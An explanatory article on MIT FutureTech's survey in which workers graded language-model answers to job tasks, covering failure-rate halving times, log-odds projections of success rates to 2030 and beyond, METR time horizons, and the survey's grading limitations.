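# How fast AI task failure rates are halving, and when near-perfect performance might arrive

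## Success rates, failure rates and what it means for failure to halve

Researchers who test artificial intelligence on work tasks usually report a success rate, the share of attempts that meet a stated standard. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated how fast the failure rate, the share of attempts that fall short, is shrinking. People graded the answers that language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) gave to text-based tasks from the graders' own occupations. The failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, according to *How will AI automation hit*, Seb Murray's summary for the MIT Sloan School of Management. If that pace holds, most such tasks will reach success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030, and near-perfect performance will come several years later. The researchers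 call this projection an upper bound, meaning a fast scenario in which recent progress continues unchecked, not a mathematical limit.

Those figures come from a later round, with more than 60,000 gradings. The version that first drew press attention, in the spring of 2026, used about 17,000 and found slightly slower progress, with a halving time of 2.4 to 3.2 years and projected success rates of 80% to 95% by 2029. Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026) reported the spring figures but warned that "good enough" is not the same as reliable, citing an error-filled report that Deloitte had produced with AI for a Canadian province. A shop that uses a model to draft product descriptions can tolerate one bad draft in ten, because somebody reads the drafts anyway and a bad one wastes only a minute. If a pharmacy uses a model to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations,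 one miss in ten is unacceptable, and one in a hundred probably is too.

### Success, failure and odds

The failure rate is 1 minus the success rate. If a model gives acceptable answers to 60 tasks out of 100, its success rate is 60% and its failure rate 40%. (Sixty percent is also the average across all the models in the MIT survey, so it makes a convenient running example.)

Success and failure rates both depend on the standard used to judge the answers. The MIT graders scored each answer from 1 to 9, and the study counts a 7 or better as a success. A 7 means the answer is "minimally sufficient", so it meets the minimum requirements and is usable without edits. Mertens and colleagues fitted curves to these scores. On those curves, answers to a task that takes a person two and three-quarter hours, the median in the survey, are minimally sufficient about 60% of the time, of at least average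 quality about 49% of the time, and superior about 26% of the time. These rates describe the same answers judged by different standards, so a halving time applies only to the standard used to measure it.

A failure rate also counts all failures equally, however serious they are. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticize the usual way of testing AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps) for this reason. An average success rate gives a formatting slip the same weight as a deleted file. It can also hide rare but severe failures, as in their example of a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. A pharmacist using the prescription checker therefore needs to know how harmful its errors are as well as how often it makes them.

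The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate. At 60% success they are 60/40, or 1.5, which means three successes for every two failures. UCLA OARC, a statistics help site at the University of California, Los Angeles, uses the example of a 0.8 probability of success, which leaves 0.2 for failure and gives odds of 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 0.41 at 60% success and 1.39 at 80%. They are zero at 50%, negative below it, and have no upper limit. Statisticians like them for trends because a straight line in log-odds can rise forever without the success rate passing 100%.

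| Success rate | Failure rate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 98% | 2% | 49 | 3.89 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 999 | 6.91 |

Unlike a projection that repeatedly halves the failure rate, a straight line in percentage points can pass 100% success, which is impossible. Axios gave the MIT result as roughly 50% success in 2024 and 65% in 2025. The two measurements are about five quarters apart, and a line through them passes 100% within three years of the second.

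Percentage points also mislead about the size of an improvement near the top of the scale. Going from 60% to 80% success is a gain of 20 points and going from 98% to 99% is a gain of one, yet both steps halve the failure rate. Points are better for judging how many mistakes disappear from a pile of 1,000 tasks, because the first step removes 200 failures and the second removes 10. The failure rate is better for judging how long a system can run unwatched, which is mostly what automation without a human checker depends on. On average, a failure turns up every 2.5 tasks at 60% success, every five at 80%, every 50 at 98% and every 100 at 99%. The 2030 projection also looks less precise in failure rates than in points. Success rates of 88% and 97% are nine points apart, but the corresponding failure rates, 12% and 3%, differ by a factor of four.

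Engineers describe high success rates by counting nines. A 90% success rate is one nine, 99% is two, 99.9% is three, and each further nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the field's slow progress was a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time reaches only the first nine, and in his experience each later one takes as much work as the one before. He loosely estimates that his team gained two or three nines in about five years. This is one engineer's recollection of a field where failures injure people, and he grants that many jobs can tolerate more failures.

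Jobs differ widely in how many nines they need. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which is nine nines for each hour. Office work rarely needs anything close to that. But in a note on the limits of its own measurements, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, judges that some tasks where reliability is critical and the output is hard to check need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating (METR, 2026). If he is right, even the top of the MIT range for 2030 falls just short of what those tasks need.

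### A constant halving time, worked by hand

The simplest reading of "failure halves every 2.5 years" is that it does so at every level, as a radioactive sample does. In symbols, with F₀ for the starting failure rate and h for the halving time:

failure after t years = F₀ × (1/2)^(t/h)

In the running example, the failure rate starts at 40%. If it halves every 2.5 years, the middle of the MIT range, it falls to 20% after 2.5 years, 10% after 5, 5% after 7.5 and 1.25% after 12.5. It falls below 1% soon after year 13. Each halving takes the same time but adds less to the success rate, from 20 percentage points for the first to 2.5 for the fourth.

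It takes about 3.3 halvings to cut a number tenfold, so on this path each nine takes a little over eight years. That fits Karpathy's view that each nine takes equal work, if the amount of work done each year stays the same. Small differences in the halving time add up over several halvings. With a halving time of 2.2 years, the failure rate reaches 1% after just under 12 years, and with 2.8 years it takes about 15.

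### A straight line in log-odds

Mertens and colleagues did not assume a constant halving time. They used a logistic model, in which the log-odds of success change in a straight line with the inputs. For a task of a given length, each year of newer models adds the same amount to the log-odds, or (what comes to the same thing) multiplies the odds by the same factor. To turn log-odds x back into a success rate p, one uses the logistic function:

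p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Its graph is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat close to 0%, steepest at 50% and nearly flat again close to 100%.

Suppose a constant-halving path and a logistic path both start at 60% success and reach 80% after 2.5 years. Constant halving cuts the failure rate in half every 2.5 years, while the logistic path multiplies the odds of success by 2.67 over the same interval, starting with a rise from 1.5 to 4.

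| Years from start | Failure rate, constant halving | Log-odds, straight line | Failure rate, straight line | Success rate, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 160% (impossible) | −1.56 | 83% | 17% |
| −2.5 | 80% | −0.58 | 64% | 36% |
| 0 | 40% | 0.41 | 40% | 60% |
| 2.5 | 20% | 1.39 | 20% | 80% |
| 5 | 10% | 2.37 | 8.6% | 91.4% |
| 7.5 | 5% | 3.35 | 3.4% | 96.6% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 4.33 | 1.3% | 98.7% |
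| 12.5 | 1.25% | 5.31 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

The last column follows an S-curve, with gains per step of 19 points, then 24, 20, 11, 5, 2 and less than 1. Extended backwards, constant halving gives an impossible failure rate of 160% within five years. It can therefore describe the later part of a technology's improvement but not all of it, whereas the logistic path always stays between 0% and 100%.

Mertens and colleagues explain this shape with calculus. If the log-odds rise by δ a year, the success rate p rises by δ × p × (1 − p) a year. The product p × (1 − p) is largest at p = 50%, where it equals 0.25, and is about 0.01 at 99%. The same yearly rise in log-odds therefore adds about 25 times as many percentage points at 50% as at 99%.

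In proportional terms, however, progress on a logistic path speeds up. The fraction of remaining failures eliminated each year is δ × p, which grows as p approaches 1. The halving time therefore shortens as success rises, in this example from 2.5 years for the first halving towards a floor of about 1.8 years. Success reaches 99% after 10.7 years, compared with 13.3 years if failures kept halving every 2.5 years.

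So "halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years" describes the rate at only one point on a curve. A reader who assumes this halving time stays constant will expect 99% success later than the researchers' model implies. But the model may be wrong about the last few percent, because most of the tasks in the survey had success rates between 40% and 70%, where a constant halving time and the model's curve are hard to tell apart.

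### Task duration, time horizon and the other half-life

All of this assumes a fixed task length, because models tend to fail more often on longer tasks. Length is usually measured as task duration, which is the time a human worker needs, not the time the AI takes. The people in the MIT survey reported durations from their own experience of the job. For most of its software tasks, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated web page, uses durations measured by timing contractors whom METR paid to do the work.

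METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the task duration at which an AI agent succeeds at a stated rate. METR runs an agent on tasks of many lengths, fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures, and finds the duration at which the curve crosses 50% (or 80%). Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. Success rates can also differ widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

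Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

Research on time horizons uses a second "half-life", which is easy to confuse with the MIT figure. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. If so, the agent's half-life is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed on 50% of one-hour tasks and 25% of two-hour tasks.

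MIT's failure-rate halving time is the number of calendar years it takes for failures on tasks of a fixed length to fall by half as models change, so a shorter time means faster progress. Ord's half-life is the increase in task length, measured in minutes of human work, that halves a given model's success rate, so a longer half-life means a better agent. Neither figure converts directly into the other, and they come from different kinds of work. Ord drew his from METR's suite of research and engineering tasks, and he leaves open whether success rates follow the same pattern on other tasks.

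## How workers graded AI output on thousands of job tasks

The graders in the MIT survey used their own judgement, without an answer key, and no answer went to a customer or an employer. The relevance of a 60% rate to real work therefore depends on which problems the researchers posed, who graded the answers and how strictly they graded.

### From job descriptions to scenarios

Mertens and colleagues started from O*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor divides occupations into tasks. One of a waiter's tasks, for example, is to prepare bills that itemize meal costs and sales taxes. The version they used lists 18,786 tasks, many of them physical. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, estimate how much time a worker of average skill would save on each task by using a text-only language model. They kept the 11,768 tasks (62.6%) with an estimated saving of more than 10%. This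 cut-off is generous compared with the 50% saving that Eloundou and colleagues required in an earlier classification of O*NET tasks.

GPT-5 then wrote six scenarios for each task, each limited to about 150 words. Each scenario describes one situation that an experienced worker might face and supplies all the information needed to deal with it. GPT-5 also rejected scenarios that a text-only program could not complete, that depended on missing information or that covered too little of the O*NET task, and it wrote replacements for up to ten rounds. The researchers dropped 232 tasks that still lacked enough valid scenarios, which left 11,536 tasks and 69,216 scenarios.

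Next, 41 models wrote answers. They were released between June 2023 and August 2025, and range from small free-to-download models such as Llama 2 7B to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. All of them ran at default settings with the same instructions, which were not tuned to suit any particular model. Answers were limited to 700 words.

### The graders and their scale

The graders came from Prolific, an online platform for recruiting study participants. They had to live in the United States, have an approval rating of at least 75% on the platform and have at least six months' experience in the occupation. Data collection began on 22 September 2025, and the July 2026 version includes everything collected up to that month.

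Each participant picked a task from a list for their occupation and read one scenario. If they did not understand it, or found it unrealistic or unrepresentative of the task, they got another. They then graded answers from five models. Nobody told them that AI had written the answers. Afterwards they said whether they had enough information to judge, and the researchers discarded the grades of those who said they did not.

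Participants chose each score according to how they thought a manager would see the answer.

| Score | What the answer needs | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting over from scratch | Not useful |
| 2 | Changes to almost everything | Not useful |
| 3 | Changes to most elements | Not useful |
| 4 | Major edits | Useful with edits |
| 5 | Moderate edits | Useful with edits |
| 6 | Minor edits | Useful with edits |
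| 7 | No edits; minimally sufficient | Useful as is |
| 8 | No edits; average quality | Useful as is |
| 9 | No edits; superior quality | Useful as is |

An answer that needs only minor edits gets a 6 and counts as a failure. Press coverage has focused on how low a 7 is. The Fortune article *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* (Bove, 2026) compared the models to a disenchanted intern who does the minimum and needs somebody to polish the rest, but work that needs polishing would not score a 7. Nine in ten answers scored 4 or higher, so at least three-quarters of the failures were drafts that a person could have repaired. A company that wants first drafts therefore gets more out of these models than a 60% success rate suggests.

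### An example: three restaurant bills

In one scenario, the payment system is down at 5:45 p.m. and a waiter must write out three bills for a party of five. Food is taxed at 8% and alcohol at 10%. Appetizers are half price before six, the nachos are free and one guest has a $15 gift card. The waiter must also split a $12 plate of calamari between two of the bills. The participant estimated that the task would take five minutes.

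A $12 plate at half price, split evenly between two bills, adds $3 to each. One model put $6 on each bill, and the participant noted factual errors in its answer. Another model put $3 on each and got all its totals right. The two answers look equally orderly, but the faulty one overcharges the table by $6.48, including tax.

A waiter can check those sums by hand, but other scenarios have no total to check. In one, a training specialist has to design a nine-month leadership programme at a manufacturing firm, including the selection criteria, the mentoring and a plan for measuring the results. A participant estimated that this would take a week, but the model's answer is still limited to 700 words.

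Graders also marked answers down for presentation, so a low score doesn't always mean the answer was wrong. One participant found a weekend staff schedule for a hotel confusing and thought it missed steps. The shifts in that schedule add up to 402 hours, well below the limit of 760, but the model said it met the limit without showing the hours. A manager might well send the schedule back for the same reason.

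### What share of answers passed

The July dataset contains 60,845 gradings of answers to 12,078 scenarios, drawn from 6,648 tasks, or 57.6% of the pool. Collection continues. The July dataset was still the latest published round in October 2026, when Neil Thompson, director of MIT FutureTech, discussed the group's research with the podcaster Ben Lorica in *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs* (2026).

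Across all models and task lengths, 60.0% of the answers were at least minimally sufficient, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27.0% were superior. About five in six of the answers that passed were thus of average quality or better, which somewhat weakens the complaint that the bar was low. A company that required superior work, however, would have to reject more than half of the passing answers.

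These averages mix strong models with weak ones. On the researchers' fitted curves, models with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size) succeed on about 64% of tasks of median length, and smaller ones on about 56%. The large models' lead is widest on short tasks. Newer models also do better than older ones of similar size, and by the third quarter of 2025 the leading models were succeeding on more than 70% of 90-minute tasks. The survey includes no model more recent than August 2025, so even the newest were almost a year old when the results were published.

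Success rates differ less between kinds of work than one might expect. The 22 job families, O*NET's broad groups of occupations, run from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. Eight of them, including both extremes, look like this:

| Job family | Gradings | Success rate | Mean duration (hours) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 600 | 49.8% | 10.1 | 0.07 |
| Life, physical and social science | 3,750 | 54.8% | 16.3 | −0.24 |
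| Computer and mathematical | 5,755 | 55.6% | 20.2 | −0.29 |
| Management | 6,510 | 56.0% | 16.8 | −0.28 |
| Education and library | 6,050 | 61.0% | 7.5 | −0.15 |
| Office and administrative support | 5,680 | 63.9% | 3.2 | −0.14 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 5,235 | 64.9% | 3.8 | −0.06 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 920 | 69.0% | 5.1 | 0.06 |

Repair work ranks highest because the survey covers only its written tasks, not physical repairs. The legal figure is uncertain because it is based on only 600 gradings, or roughly 120 scenarios. Comparisons between job families are also difficult because lawyers graded the legal answers and mechanics graded the mechanical ones. If lawyers grade more strictly, legal work will look harder for AI than it is.

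The last column of the table gives the slope, which is the change in the log-odds of success when a task takes ten times as long. For the whole survey it is −0.27, which would lower a 60% success rate to about 53%. On the fitted curve, models succeed on 65% of half-hour tasks and 54% of 25-hour tasks, a range that covers four-fifths of the gradings. Part of this small drop arises because occupations with long tasks tend to be harder for the models. When Mertens and colleagues compared tasks within the same occupation, the slope shrank to −0.17. In half of the job families, they could not distinguish it from zero.

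### Rising tides and crashing waves

The flat slope is the finding behind the paper's title. Mertens and colleagues contrast two ways automation might arrive. In a "crashing wave", models nearly always succeed on short tasks and nearly always fail on long ones, with a narrow band in between. Better models push that band towards longer tasks, so people whose work lies just beyond it see AI go from useless to competent quickly and with little warning. In a "rising tide", success rates are similar for short and long tasks, and better models raise them all together. Mertens told Murray that a wave on a beach knocks a few people over, whereas a tide rises gradually around everyone.

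To see why the slope matters so much, suppose new models multiply the odds of success by 2.7 on every task, and success on 2.5-hour tasks starts at 50%. In the table below, the wave column uses an invented steep slope of −3, and the tide column uses the survey's slope of −0.27.

| Task duration | Wave: before and after | Tide: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95% → 98% | 57% → 78% |
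| 2.5 hours | 50% → 73% | 50% → 73% |
| 25 hours | 5% → 12% | 43% → 67% |

On the steep curve, most of the improvement goes to the middle row, while on the flat curve every row gains more than 20 points. So a rising tide can still be fast, and the researchers point out that a fast one could be very disruptive. It does give workers some warning, because a model that will soon do their job well can already do it passably.

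Mertens and colleagues offer one possible explanation for why the curve is so flat, though their estimates do not depend on it. If a task is a chain of steps and one fatal mistake ruins the result, success should fall steeply as the chain grows. But a long task may instead consist of many loosely connected parts, in which case extra length adds few new ways to fail. METR's software tasks may be more chain-like, and Mertens and colleagues estimate a slope of −1.08 for them, which is four times as steep.

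In *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), a statement on the spring version, MIT FutureTech concluded that crashing waves are "the exception, not the rule". The slope alone can't establish this, because tasks differ in more than duration. Suppose a model always succeeds at summarizing contracts and always fails at staff schedules, and both kinds of task come in all lengths. Its success rate would be flat when plotted against duration. If the next model mastered schedules, the people who write them would experience a wave, but the curve would only shift up a little. METR's results for GPT-5, which always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others of the same length, suggest that such differences are common, at least in software.

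Mertens and colleagues have some evidence against such hidden waves. Newer models improved on older ones by similar amounts in all but a few job families. But a job family is a broad category, such as management, so a sudden gain on a single kind of task could disappear in its average. The survey supports a rising tide across task lengths and broad fields of work, but it is still an open question whether the same pattern holds for an individual worker's tasks.

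### How far to trust the grades

Almost every grade is one person's opinion. The 60,845 gradings average 5.04 per scenario, and the same participant graded all five answers to a scenario, so fewer than one answer in a hundred can have had a second grader. Mertens and colleagues do not report how often graders agree. Because a harsh grader is harsh to all five models, comparisons between models are more reliable than the success rates themselves.

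Random grading errors distort measured success rates much more near 100% than near 60%. In a hypothetical case where graders get one verdict in ten wrong in either direction, a true success rate of 60% would appear as 58%, but a true rate of 99% would appear as 89%, and no model could score above 90%. The survey also included no answers by human workers, so nobody knows what share of an experienced professional's answers these graders would have passed. That share is the natural benchmark for "near-perfect", and it may be well below 100%.

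The researchers threw away about 43% of the data they first collected and gathered replacements. They removed people who failed more than one of four attention checks, gave nearly the same score to every answer, rushed through the pages, contradicted themselves or reported impossible durations. This probably made the remaining grades more accurate, but it could have raised or lowered the measured success rate. Someone who gives five 8s in a row may be careless, or may have read five decent answers. If careless people mostly click high numbers, removing them lowers the measured rate.

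Mertens and colleagues compared participants who failed no attention checks with those who failed exactly one, who supplied 41% of the gradings. The two groups' success rates at median length were within a percentage point of each other, and their slopes were the same. The researchers could also verify some participants' work experience directly, and these people answered much like the rest. These checks are reassuring about the data that remain, but they don't show how the discarded 43% would have changed the average.

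Another flaw affects about a fifth of the gradings. Until 4 February 2026, participants saw the five answers in a fixed order, so a model's position could have influenced its score. After that date the order was random. The success rate at median length was about 59% in the early data and 61% in the later data, so the fixed order cannot have inflated the overall rate much and may have lowered it slightly. The slope was steeper in the early data (−0.36 against −0.24). Mertens and colleagues conclude that the flaw, if anything, biased the results against their finding of a flat curve.

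Little detailed criticism of the survey has been published. *Rising Tides*, a blog post by a self-described layperson who drafted it with the help of chatbots, praises the care behind the spring version but doubts the graders' neutrality. Prolific markets itself to AI developers, so participants may well have guessed that they were grading AI, which could have made them stricter or more lenient. The post also suggests that graders tire, or become charitable, when they judge long tasks. Leniency on long tasks would raise the success rate and flatten the slope, so it is a more serious worry for the rising-tide argument. The word limit reduces this risk somewhat, because an answer to a week-long task takes no longer to read than an answer to a short one. But it takes longer to check properly, and graders may not have tried to.

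The same people also estimated how long each task takes, and in the main survey they did so after reading the answers. Errors in these estimates don't change the overall success rate, but they do affect the slope. If some short tasks are marked as long and some long ones as short, the difference between the two groups looks smaller. Mertens and colleagues simulated how large random errors would have to be to turn METR's slope into theirs. The typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5, so that a one-hour task was recorded as taking 11 minutes or five and a half hours. They call this implausible, but accept that smaller errors may have flattened the curve somewhat.

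Their simulation covers only random errors. *Rising Tides* disputes two estimates, saying that half an hour is too short for a complicated tutoring scenario and a week is far too long for the leadership programme. If participants generally underestimated short tasks and overestimated long ones, the estimated durations would be more spread out than the real ones, and the true slope would be steeper than −0.27. Two examples are not enough to establish that pattern. This possible bias matters most for claims about week-long work, where participants' estimates are hardest to verify.

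### What the scenarios leave out

Graders saw only the finished answer. Mertens and colleagues reply that employers often judge work the same way, and that any resulting noise is unlikely to bias their estimates much. But graders may mistake wrong answers for right ones more often than the reverse, because false statements in fluent prose are easy to believe. If so, the measured success rate is too high, and more so for long documents than for restaurant bills. *Rising Tides* also objects that if a lawyer must verify every line of a "minimally sufficient" brief before filing it, much of the time saving is lost.

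Some scenarios also ask for a plan of the work instead of the work itself. The O*NET task "assist students who need extra help" became a request to outline a 30-minute tutoring session for a student with dyslexia. A good outline is useful, but tutoring is mostly reacting to what the student says. GPT-5 screened the scenarios with instructions to deduct heavily from any that covered only the planning of a hands-on task, and participants had to confirm that each scenario was representative, but this one still passed. When a scenario makes this substitution, the success rate overstates how much of the original task a model can do.

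Every scenario had to be self-contained, so the models never had to find a file, work in a company's software or ask a client what she meant. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the participants' realism check to limit the damage. Real jobs involve a good deal of finding out what the task is. Leaving that part out raises the success rate, and it is one reason why Mertens told Murray not to read the rates as the share of tasks that firms can or should automate today. (The cost of fitting AI into a business is another.)

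The same design also held the models back. They had one attempt and could not look anything up or correct a mistake that somebody pointed out. In ordinary use, a waiter who noticed the calamari error could have had it fixed in seconds. The standard instructions may not have suited every model, and the 700-word limit may have hurt on tasks that call for a long document, though the researchers think it seldom mattered because 84% of answers stayed under 600 words. These restrictions lower the success rate relative to what a worker could get from the same model in ordinary use. It is unclear how far they offset the effect of the missing files and clients, and the answer surely differs between a translator's job and a project manager's.

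Finally, the researchers chose tasks that a language model could plausibly help with. This does not bias conclusions about such tasks, and Mertens and colleagues say they do not claim rapid automation across all human work. *Rising Tides* objects to the screening instructions, which told GPT-4 to consider AI advances expected over the following one to two years. But those instructions would have let in some tasks that were still too hard for the models, lowering their success rate. On the other hand, GPT-5 wrote and vetted the scenarios and was also one of the models that answered them, which may have given it an advantage.

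The bias becomes large when the 60% is applied to work in general. The screen removed 7,018 tasks, more than a third of O*NET. If the models failed at all of those and succeeded at 60% of the rest, their success rate across all O*NET tasks, weighted equally, would be about 38%.

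## From the trend to 2030 and to 99% success

Mertens and colleagues assume that each year of new models will keep adding the same amount to the log-odds of success. On that assumption, leading models in 2030 would give minimally sufficient answers to most of the survey's tasks 88% to 97% of the time, with short tasks near the top of the range and long ones near the bottom. Success rates are lower under stricter standards.

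| Standard | Success rate in the survey, all 41 models | Projected success rate, 2030 | Projected failure rate, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 60.0% | 88–97% | 3–12% |
| Average worker or better | 49.7% | 85–96% | 4–15% |
| Superior | 27.0% | 78–91% | 9–22% |

The survey column includes old and small models, so it understates the leading models' starting success rates. Superior answers were 33 points rarer than minimally sufficient ones in the survey, but the projected gap for 2030 is only 6 to 10 points. Part of that narrowing comes from the S-curve, on which differences between success rates shrink as they approach 100%. Newer models have also improved somewhat more on the strictest standard. In the data behind the spring version, models released in 2025 beat older ones on one-hour tasks by about 0.32 in log-odds when a minimally sufficient answer counted as a success,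 and by about 0.40 when only a superior one did. Even so, a client who requires superior work in 2030 would reject two to three times as many answers as one who accepts minimally sufficient work.

Mertens and colleagues also expect near-perfect success at average-worker quality by about 2035, though they do not plot that part of the projection. They define near-perfect only as "close to 100%", which is imprecise. If the log-odds at that standard rise by about 0.41 a year (the pace for minimally sufficient work), a success rate of 85% to 96% in 2030 would become roughly 98% to 99.5% in 2035. About one answer in 45 would fall short at the lower rate, and about one in 190 at the higher rate.

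### Why the April figures looked lower

The version that MIT FutureTech announced on 6 April 2026 projected 80% to 95% success by 2029, whereas the later range of 88% to 97% is for 2030. One more year at the July pace raises 80% to 86% and 95% to 97%, so most of the increase comes from the later date rather than from greater optimism among the researchers.

The ranges also cover different sets of tasks. The April figure marks the curves as well supported only for the middle 90% of task durations, while the July figure does so for the middle 98%. Including more very short and very long tasks should widen a range, yet the July range is narrower (9 points, compared with 15 in April). The later date also explains part of this, because success rates bunch together as they approach 100%. The rest comes from the July dataset, which is three and a half times as large and gave a somewhat different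 curve.

### The median task, year by year

The published coefficients come from a logistic model that Mertens and colleagues fitted to the grades of the leading models. For a task of median length, 2.75 hours, and the minimally sufficient standard, they reduce to a short formula:

log-odds of success = 1.0 + 0.41 × (years since January 2026)

The dates below are calculations from that formula with the coefficients rounded, and do not appear in the paper.

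| Date | Log-odds | Success rate | One failure in every |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 1.00 | 73% | 4 tasks |
| January 2028 | 1.82 | 86% | 7 tasks |
| January 2030 | 2.64 | 93% | 15 tasks |
| January 2032 | 3.46 | 97% | 33 tasks |
| Late 2034 | 4.60 | 99% | 100 tasks |
| Mid-2040 | 6.91 | 99.9% | 1,000 tasks |

The success rate rises by 20 points in the first four years and by less than six points in the next almost five years. Around the start of 2033, it would reach the 98% that a METR researcher suggested for critical, hard-to-check work.

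Each further tenfold cut in failures, such as from 1% to 0.1%, takes about 5.6 years. When failures are already rare, such a cut multiplies the odds of success by about ten. That adds 2.30 to the log-odds, which rise by 0.41 a year. Success would therefore reach 99.99% in early 2046. One miss in a hundred was probably still too many for the prescription checker, and it would not get down to one in a thousand until 2040, even if progress doesn't slow.

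Task length makes little difference to these dates. Mertens and colleagues estimate that a task twice as long reaches any given success rate only 2.7 months later, because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. A 24-hour task is a little over three doublings longer than the median one, so it would reach 99% in mid-2035. A five-minute task would reach it in the second half of 2033. The field of work matters more: the survey's gap between legal and repair tasks is 0.8 in log-odds, so if both fields improve at the same pace, legal work stays about two years behind repair work.

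### Small changes in the assumptions, large changes in the date

The formula has only two numbers, so it is easy to see how an error in either would change the result. One of them, the yearly gain of 0.41, is uncertain. When Mertens and colleagues refitted the model using ratings from graders with different records on the attention checks, they got values between 0.336 and 0.414. Future progress could also be slower. And some answers might fail however good the models become, because a grader misread them or because the scenario had no answer that everyone would accept.

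| Assumption | Success in January 2030 | Date of 99% | Date of 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace continues | 93% | Late 2034 | 2040 |
| Yearly gain of 0.336 from January 2026 | 91% | Late 2036 | 2043 |
| Yearly gain halves from January 2026 | 86% | Mid-2043 | Late 2054 |
| Recent pace, but graders always reject 3% of answers | 91% | Never | Never |

If progress runs at half the recent pace, the projected success rate for 2030 drops by only seven points, but 99% success comes almost nine years later. Planners can therefore misjudge the pace by a factor of two and still be roughly right about how good the models will be in 2030, but not about when they will reach 99%.

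The scenario in the last row is harder to guard against because a 3% floor under the failure rate is nearly invisible today. At 70% success, the floor would account for one failure in ten, and no one could identify those failures from the grades. By the early 2030s it would account for most failures, and the measured success rate would stall just below 97% even though the models were still improving. Random grading errors alone could produce such a floor.

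The S-curve flattens near the top, so the date when AI will reach a given success rate is much less certain than the success rate on a given date. The success rate on the median task rises by about 2.5 points a year at 93%, but by about 0.4 points a year at 99%. If the true curve is half a point below the fitted one, AI would reach 93% two or three months later than predicted, and 99% more than a year later.

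This problem gets worse the further the trend is extrapolated. The fitted trend covers about five quarters, from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. January 2030 is about three and a half times that span past the end of the data, and late 2034 is about seven times.

### Curves that agree now and part company later

All of these scenarios use the logistic curve or a simple variant of it. Most tasks in the survey lie between 44% and 67% success on the July curves. Many S-shaped curves look alike in that range but can differ a great deal by the time they reach 99%.

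One alternative to the logistic model assumes that fatal mistakes occur at random during a task and that an AI model makes H of them on average. The chance of making none, and so succeeding, is e^(−H), which means H is 0.40 at 67% success and 0.01 at 99%. If newer AI models cut H by a fixed percentage each year, the success rate follows a complementary log-log curve. Mertens and colleagues derive this curve from the same picture of work as a chain of steps that they use to motivate the logistic model, but with a different assumption about how fatal errors accumulate.

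A second alternative curve is useful here because it treats success the way the previous curve treats failure. Suppose an answer succeeds if at least one of several independent approaches works, as when someone can retry after a failure. If the expected number of working approaches is G, the chance of success is 1 − e^(−G), and newer models raise G by a fixed percentage each year. Mertens and colleagues do not propose this curve, and their survey allowed only one attempt.

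The table shows how long the median task would take on each curve. The two alternatives take the same time as the logistic curve to climb from 44% to 67%, and in that range the three curves never differ by much more than one percentage point. Noise in the grades could easily hide a difference that small.

| Curve | 44% to 67% | 67% to 90% | 67% to 99% | 67% to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 9.5 years | 15.1 years |
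| Random fatal mistakes | 2.3 years | 4.3 years | 11.9 years | 19.3 years |
| At least one approach works | 2.3 years | 2.6 years | 5.1 years | 6.5 years |

The estimates for 90% success differ by less than two years, and those for 99.9% by almost 13 years. On the logistic curve, success on the median task passed 67% in the spring of 2025, so it would reach 99% around May 2030 on the fastest of these curves and in early 2037 on the slowest.

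Mertens and colleagues checked this by repeating the projection with a complementary log-log curve, and report that their results hold. This is good evidence that the 2030 range does not depend on the choice of a logistic curve. It is much weaker evidence about the date of near-perfect performance, because the survey contains no group of tasks with success near 99% on which to compare the two curves. Both curves also assume that as success nears 100%, failures keep shrinking towards zero by a roughly fixed share each year, with no floor. The researchers warn that in the tails, other curves "could yield materially different estimates" of when AI reaches a given success rate.

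A straight line in log-odds can mislead even where there are plenty of data, as in METR's software tests. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line between log-odds and log task duration with a flexible curve shared by all the systems. The curve was almost flat for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a 30-minute task is not much harder for AI than a two-minute one. When they fitted each version to some of the task families and tested it on the others, the flexible curve did better on all 12 measures. It also moved several systems' time horizons outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals.

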